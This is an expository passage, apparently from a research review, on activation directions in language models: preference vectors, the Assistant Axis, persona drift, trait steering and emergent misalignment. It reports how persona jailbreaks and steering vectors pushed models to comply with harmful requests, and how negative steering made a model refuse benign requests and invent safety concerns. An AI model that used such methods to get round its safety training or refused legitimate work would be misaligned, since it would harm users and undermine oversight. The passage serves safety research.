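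### From pairwise choices to a preference vector

For the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues started from what a model chooses, with no feedback on its performance. An earlier account of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula that links these choices to the fitted utilities:

P(model chooses A) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The model chooses between two tasks of equal utility with a probability of 50% each, and chooses a task whose utility is higher by 1 with a probability of 84%. With about 15 comparisons per task, the utilities correlated at 0.94 with those from repeat runs. For Gemma-3-27B, mathematics and fiction had high utilities and harmful requests had low ones.

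The probe then predicts a task's utility from activations on that task alone, so it can't work by detecting which of two tasks the model is about to name. In the earlier account, its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.82 when the tasks came from a topic left out of its training.

Even on new topics, the probe might rely on descriptive features of a task, such as whether it has a definite answer. To test this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector summarising its content. The encoder does not share Gemma's preferences, so the second probe's predictions should come mostly from the description of the task.

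The first encoder reached a correlation of only 0.35 on new topics. A reader objected that, with 22 million parameters, it was too weak for a fair comparison. A much larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, came close to the 0.63 that a probe on Gemma's base model had reached. Descriptive content therefore accounts for much more of the preferences than the first comparison suggested. In the later paper, the preference probe still outperformed the larger encoder in both Gemma and Qwen, and by a wider margin on new topics.

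Gilg and colleagues point out that the encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline, because its probe was also trained on the utilities and could pick up some evaluation from the text. The encoder's probe separated true from false claims about as well as the preference probe did, and was better at separating harmful from benign requests in the user's turn. It is therefore more informative to compare how the two probes' readings change when the model's preferences change.

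### The evil persona and other changes of preference

Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's preferences with short prompts while keeping the tasks the same. For example, they might pair a prompt expressing a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics with a mathematics problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the change in the probe's reading correlated at 0.88 with the change in how often the model chose the task. They also altered one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a topic. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task on that topic had the largest change in reading out of 50 tasks.

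The evil persona was the most demanding of these tests. The prompt describes Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Under this prompt, Gemma's choices were roughly the opposite of its usual ones. Gilg and colleagues paired each of about 500 harmful requests with a similar benign one and subtracted the benign reading from the harmful reading. At the end of the assistant's turn, the difference was −4.52 for the default assistant and +1.15 for the evil persona. The text encoder's reading stayed negative with the same persona prompt, so the words of the prompt and the request do not explain the reversal on their own.

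The change of sign appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's turn. At the end of the user's turn, and at both positions in Qwen-3.5-122B, the difference shrank towards zero but stayed negative. Gemma also showed a change of sign for truth. With a prompt that made the model a compulsive liar, Cohen's d between true and false claims went from +1.9 to −1.84 at the end of the user's turn. A control persona that claims to have experiences of its own, but does not reverse the assistant's preferences, reduced the differences without changing their sign.

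### How steering changes the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices by adding the preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. Across 150 task pairs, the probability of choosing a given task went from about 0.01 at one end of the steering range to 0.99 at the other. At the strongest setting, the vector added or subtracted was 6% of the usual activation length. The researchers chose this limit after seeing the results for those pairs, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

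The effect in the earlier account was much weaker, about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had no firm preference. That experiment used a direction from layer 31. In the later paper, steering worked best in layers 17 to 26, with a peak at layer 23, so the choice of layer may explain much of the difference.

Gilg and colleagues also ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end-of-turn marker from one run into the other. If the marker holds the choice, this should make the model pick the other task. Copying at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices, but copying at layer 35 had almost no effect. The model seems to evaluate the tasks first, then store its choice at the marker, and finish reading it from there by layer 35.

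The stored choice includes both a position and a task. In one set of prompts, copying the marker into another prompt reversed about 84% of choices. The rate fell to 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, which indicates that part of the signal is to pick whichever task is in a certain position. The rest of the effect required the preferred task to be present.

Steering with the preference vector can control the model's choice, but the model doesn't need that vector to choose. After Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice is spread over many other directions. Several of those also predicted utilities for familiar topics, but predictions for new topics collapsed once the preference vector was removed.

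Steering with the vector at every token also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Negative steering made it refuse some benign requests and invent safety concerns about them.

### Transfer across personas

Different characters might share one representation of what they prefer or use separate ones. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas in Gemma, including the default assistant, a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona, and tested each probe on the other six. Their baseline was the correlation between the two personas' utilities, which is about how well a probe would do if it only repeated the first persona's preferences. The probes beat this baseline in all 42 combinations, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The assistant's vector also steered the choices of every prompted persona they tested.

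The sharing between personas is partial. The weights of the seven probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, although probes with different weights can still give similar readings. When a probe trained on one persona made predictions for another, its errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. With 2,000 training tasks in total, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

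Transfer is less certain when a character comes from fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default model's probe beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. But there was almost no transfer between the default assistant in Qwen-3.5-122B and a version the researchers fine-tuned into a sadist. The assistant probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist probe's predictions at +0.05 with the assistant's, though each probe predicted its own persona's utilities well. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they claim only that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

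### Preference or compliance?

Compliance with the prompt could also explain the evil-persona result. The persona prompt tells the model to want harmful tasks, so choosing one follows the prompt, and a vector that measured compliance would change sign in the same way. Some of the steering results seem to support this reading. Under the evil prompt, Gemma sometimes refuses to play the character, and positive steering makes it play the part fully. The same steering does not make the default assistant evil.

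Gilg and colleagues first argue that the vector does not encode compliance, because they can use it to steer a persona against its own prompt. When they add the vector at the tokens of a benign task, the evil persona picks that task over a harmful one. A compliance vector should push the persona towards the harmful task wherever they add it.

They also note that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, and that it transfers to the fine-tuned characters in Llama, which have no persona prompt to obey. A prompt that expresses a love of mathematics and a hatred of cheese doesn't specify how to treat a mathematics problem about cheese, yet the probe's reading still follows the model's choice. Moving the evil prompt to an earlier turn in the conversation barely weakened the steering.

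These replies make it unlikely that the model is simply complying with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues accept that other explanations remain, including a more general form of instruction following and the salience of a task in its context. Salience is harder to exclude, because adding a vector at a task's tokens might only make the model more likely to mention that task next, so that it chooses the task without preferring it. Asking which task the model would rather avoid could help to distinguish salience from preference. If the vector marks salience, positive steering should make the model name the steered task whether it is asked what to choose or what to avoid, whereas if the vector marks preference, the effect should reverse when the model is asked what to avoid, as it did when Berg and Kaiser asked models which zone to avoid.

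### Progress and preference compared

The two directions differ most clearly in what happens when researchers steer an option inside the user's prompt:

| | Value axis | Preference vector |
|---|---|---|
| Property | How well the assistant's attempt is going | How favourable a task is to the current persona |
| Data | Tokens before and after a success in a game | Choices between pairs of tasks |
| Effects of steering | Stated confidence, backtracking, length of code | Choice of task, refusals |
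| Steering an option in the user's prompt | Does not make the model choose it more | Moves the probability of choosing it from 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Models with steering results | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B |

The word-training experiment suggests that a model's sense of its progress is connected to its preferences, since training on choices raised the reading for progress. The two could still differ, because a model could be confident about a task it would rather not do, or prefer a task it is likely to fail. The boundary axis is more like the preference vector than the value axis is, because it responds to options in the user's prompt and affects which one the model picks, though its effect is far smaller than the preference vector's.

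The evidence for each direction comes mainly from one model. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, where it separated tokens for new criteria with an AUROC of about 0.8, but they did not repeat the confidence and steering experiments there. They also chose most of their tests because they strongly expected a particular result, so the axis may behave differently elsewhere.

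The preference vector predicted preferences better in a larger model but steered choices much less. The probe in Qwen-3.5-122B correlated at 0.946 with held-out utilities, yet steering along it moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The steering test in Qwen was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering up to 40 times as strongly did not help. Gilg and colleagues note that Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make steering at a single layer less effective. Larger models may also keep the preferences of different personas more separate.

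The two published directions come from different models with different activation spaces, so cosine similarity can't be used to compare them. A direct comparison would require building both directions in one model and testing it on tasks where its preference doesn't match its expected success, such as hard problems of a kind it prefers and easy problems of a kind it avoids.

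## Directions for personas and character traits

A model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues, for example, found that a model's choices reversed when it played an evil persona. If the character has a direction, a projection onto it could show when a model has stopped acting as its usual assistant. Researchers have built a single axis that separates the default assistant from other characters, and persona vectors for individual traits such as evil or sycophancy.

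### A map of 275 characters

The single axis comes from the Assistant Axis study, which Lu and colleagues published in January 2026. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in 275 roles, ranging from lawyer and gamer to oracle and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then separated full role-play from partial role-play, in which the model takes on some of the character but still calls itself an AI. Many roles had a separate vector for each type, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", so the 275 roles yielded up to 463 vectors.

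These vectors vary along relatively few directions. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of their variance. The first component runs from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like reviewers and consultants. It was very similar across models, with the roles' positions on it correlating at more than 0.92 between every pair. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but not in Gemma, and the third differed more.

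The default assistant is near one end of the first component but well inside the range on the next nine. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearest end on the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine.

The 70% figure describes averages over many responses, and averaging removes most of the variation in topic and wording. Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses taken individually, the persona components explained only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. The remaining variance probably includes much of the variation in content and syntax.

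Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis at each layer as

a = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the full role-play vectors)

The default assistant answered the same 240 questions as the characters, so the difference between the two averages does not come from the questions. The axis also resembled the first component outside the middle layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer. The two directions are clearly related, though not identical, and they worked about equally well in the study's interventions.

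The subtraction also captures any difference in style between the assistant and the characters. Of 240 trait vectors in Qwen, those for "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards the assistant end of the axis, and those for "enigmatic" and "dramatic" pointed away from it. A low reading could therefore mean that the model has taken on another identity, or just that it is writing dramatically.

### Steering away from the assistant

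Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects identity by asking questions like "What is your name?" of models in 50 roles, such as debugger and economist, that models usually adopt while still calling themselves AI. Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role gave its own name and developer, but when steered away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

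All three models took on new identities more often when steered this way. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma usually took on non-human characters, and Llama was split evenly between the two. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. The end of the axis opposite the assistant therefore does not represent a single character, which is expected because the direction was built by subtracting an average of hundreds of characters.

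Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to manipulate. Lu and colleagues combined harmful questions with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character who would comply. The models gave harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time with these jailbreaks, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate significantly, usually because the model gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist asked for ways to disrupt businesses, steering led it to propose boycotts instead of vandalism.

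### Persona drift

In persona drift, a model moves away from its usual assistant character during a conversation without being told to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 of each kind and up to 15 turns in each conversation. The readings stayed in the assistant's range in coding and writing conversations. They fell much further when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness. The pattern held for all three models tested and for all three that played the user.

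The readings mostly followed the latest message rather than sliding gradually, as the word "drift" suggests. A regression on the content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the reading for the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the reading had changed since the previous reply. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and ordinary requests for explanations later brought its reading back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeat runs.

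This dependence on the latest message makes the readings harder to interpret. A reply about grief differs from a reply about code in topic and tone even when the character is the same, and some of the fall in the reading may come from those differences. A stronger test would compare replies on the same topic with and without a change of character.

The readings partly predict later behaviour. Lu and colleagues began conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. With higher readings meaning closer to the assistant, the reading on the first reply had a correlation of −0.39 to −0.52 with the rate of harmful replies, which accounts for 15–27% of the variance. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more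 harmful answers. Distance from the assistant therefore indicates that the character has changed, but not whether the new character is dangerous.

Coding conversations may be less stable than these readings suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long coding sessions from real users. They copied one session up to each of 12 points, added an unrelated personal question to each copy and gave the copies to 23 models. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. For 17 of the 23 models, a judge rated the answers at least 0.30 points less assistant-like after the real session than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, one model's answer after the filler was that it had no favourite programming language, but after the coding session its answer was Python.

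The two findings are compatible. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues switched to another subject and judged the model's text. The change Ding and colleagues found is also much milder, since a preference for Python is harmless. It often appeared by the first measurement rather than building up, and coding sessions unrelated to the original had a similar effect. A short reminder of the assistant's identity, with an example of the expected format, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

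In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated what such changes consist of. They used sparse autoencoders to break down activations in Gemma-3-4B while the model answered emotional messages as the assistant or as one of four characters, or wrote stories. After filtering out features that only tracked the wording of the prompt, they found that the assistant and the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features at an early, a middle and a late layer, while the assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. The model therefore seems to keep part of the assistant's representation when it plays a character such as a janitor, but not when it writes a story about one.

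Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish a detached assistant from a model immersed in a scene. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated these features even without a request for role-play, and the replies became theatrical. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns. If a model can become immersed while keeping much of its assistant identity, a single "assistant-like" score combines immersion and identity, which can change separately.

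### Keeping activations within a normal range

Constant steering towards the assistant changes every reply, including normal ones. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the reading falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − a·min(h·a − τ, 0)

Here a is the axis scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2a and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

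They tried this on Qwen and Llama with several thresholds and ranges of layers. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with τ at the 25th percentile of the readings from the experiment that mapped the characters. Capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

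If a jailbreak works 65–88% of the time, a 60% reduction still leaves it working about 26–35% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these tests, so the trade-off might be slightly worse on new ones.

They then replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one, a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had originally called the user a pioneer, but with capping it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised signs of serious distress. These cases show that capping can help outside jailbreaks, but we can't tell from a few selected conversations how often it does.

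### Persona vectors during pretraining

Models may learn these directions before anyone trains them to be assistants. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis from the assistant-trained versions of two models to steer the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. When the base models completed "My job is to", steering towards the assistant made them describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The axis seems to build on ideas about helpful people that the models had already learned.

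In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They built vectors from 17 intermediate versions of the model and tested whether each could steer the version it came from. Usable vectors first appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not for every trait. The evil vector reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens of training text, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

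Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the fully post-trained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the direction and that later training only changes how strongly the model expresses the trait. Training on example answers weakened the effect of the impolite vector. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only at the next stage, direct preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

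But the vectors changed during pretraining. The earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end, so only about 9% (0.3²) of the final vector's squared length lay along the early one. A similarity of 0.3 is far above chance for vectors with thousands of entries, and it was enough for steering, but most of the final direction developed later. Early in training, the evil responses used to build the vectors also came to include more sadism (harm done for pleasure).

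The results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, starting from its earliest available version, at 1.4% of pretraining. The exception was the evil trait. Its vectors from versions trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model. Whether a vector still works after post-training therefore depends on the trait and the model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether the format of the text affects the result. They built three versions of the evil vector in OLMo, one each from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and tested each version in all three formats. All three vectors worked, but their effect depended heavily on the test format. On a scale from 0 to 100, they raised the evil score by 19 to 26 points in dialogue but by only 4 to 7 points in narration.

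### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies of persona vectors cover a handful of traits. In July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. Let B be the average score without steering, and Δ the average rise at the strongest steering setting. They sorted the traits as follows:

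- **Natural:** B is at least 70 and Δ at most 10, so the model already expresses the trait by default.
- **Steerable:** B is below 70 and Δ at least 10, so the trait is latent but steering can bring it out.
- **Intractable:** B is below 70 and Δ at most 10, or the model will not produce the examples needed to build a vector.

The numbers of natural, steerable and intractable traits were:

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
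|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (e.g. empathy) | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (e.g. sarcasm) | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary teaching (e.g. patience) | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic (e.g. resourcefulness) | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the table leaves out evil, for which the model refused to produce examples.

To check the clinician traits against expert opinion, Zeng and colleagues asked a board-certified psychologist, who had not seen the results, which ones are desirable. The psychologist chose seven. Six of these were the natural traits in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was natural in either. The one mismatch was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. The agreement on 16 of 17 traits is very unlikely to be chance, although it reflects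 one person's judgement. It also depends only on whether each trait is natural, which can be determined almost entirely from the unsteered replies.

Zeng and colleagues found that steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable traits, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. They conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Lowering such traits is a better test, which Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran in *PERSONA* with vectors from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding their "calm" vector barely changed a starting score of 96.1, but subtracting it lowered the score to 54.8. Traits a model already shows strongly may therefore have directions that work, even if adding them has little effect.

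### Combining traits

Adding two persona vectors to Qwen3-8B often made at least one of the traits weaker than it was alone, which suggests that the traits are not independent. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, which they called constructive, both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points compared with its best score alone. In 67 dominant pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other weakened. In the remaining 40, called destructive, both traits lost more than 20 points.

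All 40 destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. The three pairs of natural traits were all constructive, and pairs of one natural and one steerable trait were either constructive (26) or dominant (22). Natural traits seem to survive being combined. However, Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at full strength, so the total push was larger than for either alone (about 1.4 times as large for two perpendicular vectors of equal length). Some of the losses may come from disturbing the model too much rather than from a conflict between the traits.

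Feng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They built a vector for each end of each trait and describe the vectors as approximately perpendicular, with predictable effects when added or subtracted. For most traits, steering strength correlated at more than 0.9 with scores on a personality questionnaire they had adapted into everyday scenarios. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness.

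That last result would also occur if both vectors made the model more pleasant, so subtraction is a better test of independence. When Feng and colleagues subtracted the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" vector, extraversion stayed high and agreeableness fell, so the two traits are at least partly separable. They also found overlaps, such as a positive cosine similarity between "nervous" and "careless", but report that the resulting side effects were predictable.

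### Are trait directions independent?

Low cosines between trait directions seem to support their independence. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.09 between Big Five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. By the spillover formula for overlapping axes, a cosine of 0.09 means that pushing the activation along one trait direction moves it only 9% as far along another.

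However, the average cosine can be small even when traits overlap strongly, because positive and negative values cancel. Five traits form ten pairs, and if six pairs had a cosine of +0.4 and four had −0.4, the average would be 0.08. Some cancellation probably occurred, because neuroticism had a negative cosine with conscientiousness and extraversion in every model that Li and colleagues tested. They treat adding trait vectors as a first approximation and note that the effects on behaviour are not linear.

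Even perpendicular vectors may not change traits separately. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each Big Five trait and had a judge score all five traits from 1 to 5, so the largest possible gap between steering up and steering down was 4 points. Steering Llama on openness produced a gap of 3.1 points in openness and a gap of 3.5 in the opposite direction in neuroticism. After they made the five vectors exactly perpendicular, the gaps were still 2.9 and 3.0, although the spillover formula predicts no side effect.

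The formula describes the activation at the layer where the push happens. Later layers process that activation non-linearly, so separate pushes can still change the same words. The traits also overlap in the text, because a warm and curious reply will look open, agreeable and calm to almost any judge.

As a side effect, more openness came with more agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and with less neuroticism. Most people would consider all of these changes improvements. Bhandari and colleagues interpret them as movement along a broader social axis, which resembles the general good–bad dimension that dominates word vectors. The judge may also contribute to the pattern if it rates generally pleasant replies favourably on every trait.

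These results conflict with those of Feng and colleagues less than the titles and abstracts suggest. Feng and colleagues mainly checked whether the intended traits changed, while Bhandari and colleagues looked for the largest unintended change. Bhandari and colleagues also moved scores by about three of the four available points, and steering that strong may hide distinctions that weaker steering would preserve. The best-supported conclusion is that researchers can combine some traits predictably, but a low cosine similarity between the traits' directions does not guarantee it.

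Bhandari and colleagues found that making the vectors perpendicular also made Llama's responses less fluent, perhaps because it removed something the traits share that the model needs to write well. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trains each new vector on activations that earlier vectors have already shifted, so that the training accounts for their effects. Without this step, the method succeeded significantly less often at producing several traits at once.

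### What the maps add to prompting

Zeng and colleagues reproduced much of the 53-trait map without any vectors, using only B, the score without steering. Their shortcut labels a trait natural if B is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. This gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Agreement is high partly because B also decides most of the labels in the full procedure. Still, a researcher who only wants to sort traits can usually prompt the model and score its replies instead of running the full procedure, which takes up to about 13 hours of GPU time per trait.

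Researchers don't often find a trait with these vectors that they couldn't find by prompting, because the standard pipeline builds the vectors from examples in which a prompt has usually already brought out the trait. Steering also lets them measure how much the trait increases when the instructions stay neutral.

The evil trait in gpt-oss-20b is the clearest exception. Because the model refused to produce evil examples, Zeng and colleagues built the vector from a public version fine-tuned to ignore such limits. When they added this vector to the original model, its evil score rose to 61.6 at the best setting. Some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning, which included statements that it was heading towards harmful content, followed by a change of course. Prompting alone would have suggested that the original model could not produce this behaviour. However, Zeng and colleagues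 did not compare the vector with random or shuffled ones of the same length, so part of the effect could come from disrupting the model's refusals in general.

Steering vectors control personality only slightly better than good prompts do. On a test of Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B, Feng and colleagues' vectors scored 9.60 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for detailed trait descriptions in the prompt and 8.39 for single adjectives. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors when the two conflicted.

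Researchers can use the Assistant Axis to get a reading for every reply without deciding in advance which trait to look for. They can then cap activations only when the reading is unusual, which leaves most normal activations unchanged. To find out whether the reading gives an earlier or more accurate warning than a judge model, researchers would need to run both on the same conversations and compare how many harmful replies each predicts and how many false alarms each raises.

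## Directions for misalignment after fine-tuning

A model can take on a bad character through training as well as through a prompt. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The intent implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

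Researchers measure the effect by asking the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled text. The rates depend heavily on the questions, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48.

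### A direction shared by several datasets

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports produces emergent misalignment more reliably than fine-tuning on insecure code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of misalignment.

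The team first extracted this direction in 2025 from a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had been trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. At each of the model's 48 layers, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in an answer, then subtracted the mean for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned ones. When they added the direction at a single middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

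They tested removal on a smaller medical fine-tune, in which LoRA added weights at only nine layers. Removing each layer's own direction lowered misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, and removing a single direction lowered it to 1%. They then took a direction from this medical model and removed it from a model trained on extreme sports data. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, so more than a fifth of it remained. This transfer is still the best evidence for a shared direction, because the medical model was not trained on the sports data.

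Training on bad medical advice can make a model misaligned in general, apparently because this is an easier way to fit the data than learning to give only bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues found that the narrow solution exists and has its own direction, but that training reaches it only with an extra penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

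### Two vectors with a cosine of 0.04

LoRA usually adds small matrices at many layers. The team also tried the smallest possible version, a single adapter made of two vectors, a and b, which changes the output of one layer by

(a·x) b

Here x is the input to the part of the layer that the adapter modifies. The change always lies along b and varies only in size from token to token, so training has in effect produced a steering vector. This adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The difference-in-means direction at the same layer also causes misalignment, but its cosine similarity with b was only 0.04.

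Cosines between random vectors with 5,120 entries, the length of Qwen2.5-14B's activation vectors, have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a cosine of 0.04 is a little above chance. At that cosine, only 0.16% (0.04²) of b's squared length lies along the other vector.

The team gave two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that both vectors contain the same misalignment direction, mixed with a lot of irrelevant variation. Removing the difference-in-means direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, so a part with only 0.16% of b's squared length accounted for almost a third of its effect. However, removing the same direction from the model's activations reduced misalignment by 76%, so b must also act through something else that ends up along this direction.

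The second explanation is that later layers turn different inputs into similar outputs. When the team steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine of 0.42, well above that for random vectors. A low cosine at one layer is therefore weak evidence that two vectors do different things. Bhandari and colleagues also found that perpendicular personality vectors had overlapping effects.

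### Features for bad and good personas

Difference in means requires the researcher to decide in advance what to compare. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead searched for what had changed inside OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after training on bad advice, and then steered GPT-4o along each one.

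Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, and several of them represented misaligned characters. Adding the strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes revealed a problem before the sampled answers did. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", which is also consistent with the idea of a persona.

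In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that many of the features whose activation fell after fine-tuning relate to answering questions and giving advice. The feature with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message, and its direction makes answers more neutral and practical. Restoring this feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

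Many of these assistant features did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the misaligned personas as active drivers. We would not expect this asymmetry if the assistant and a villain were opposite ends of a single line. It is easier to explain if leaving the assistant role and adopting a harmful one are partly separate changes, which also fits the finding that an angel and a demon are about equally far along the Assistant Axis.

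Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along one jailbreak-persona feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. That feature was exceptional, as only about 20% of the features they selected for steering could cause any misalignment, although randomly chosen features from the same list almost never did.

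The results also suggest that a misaligned model can take on more than one bad character. On the same prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B made the model respond as a megalomaniac, a moraliser about gender roles and a political agitator. The features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security advice. A feature can therefore be enough to cause misalignment without being the one that a particular dataset activates.

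### The Semantic Valence Vector

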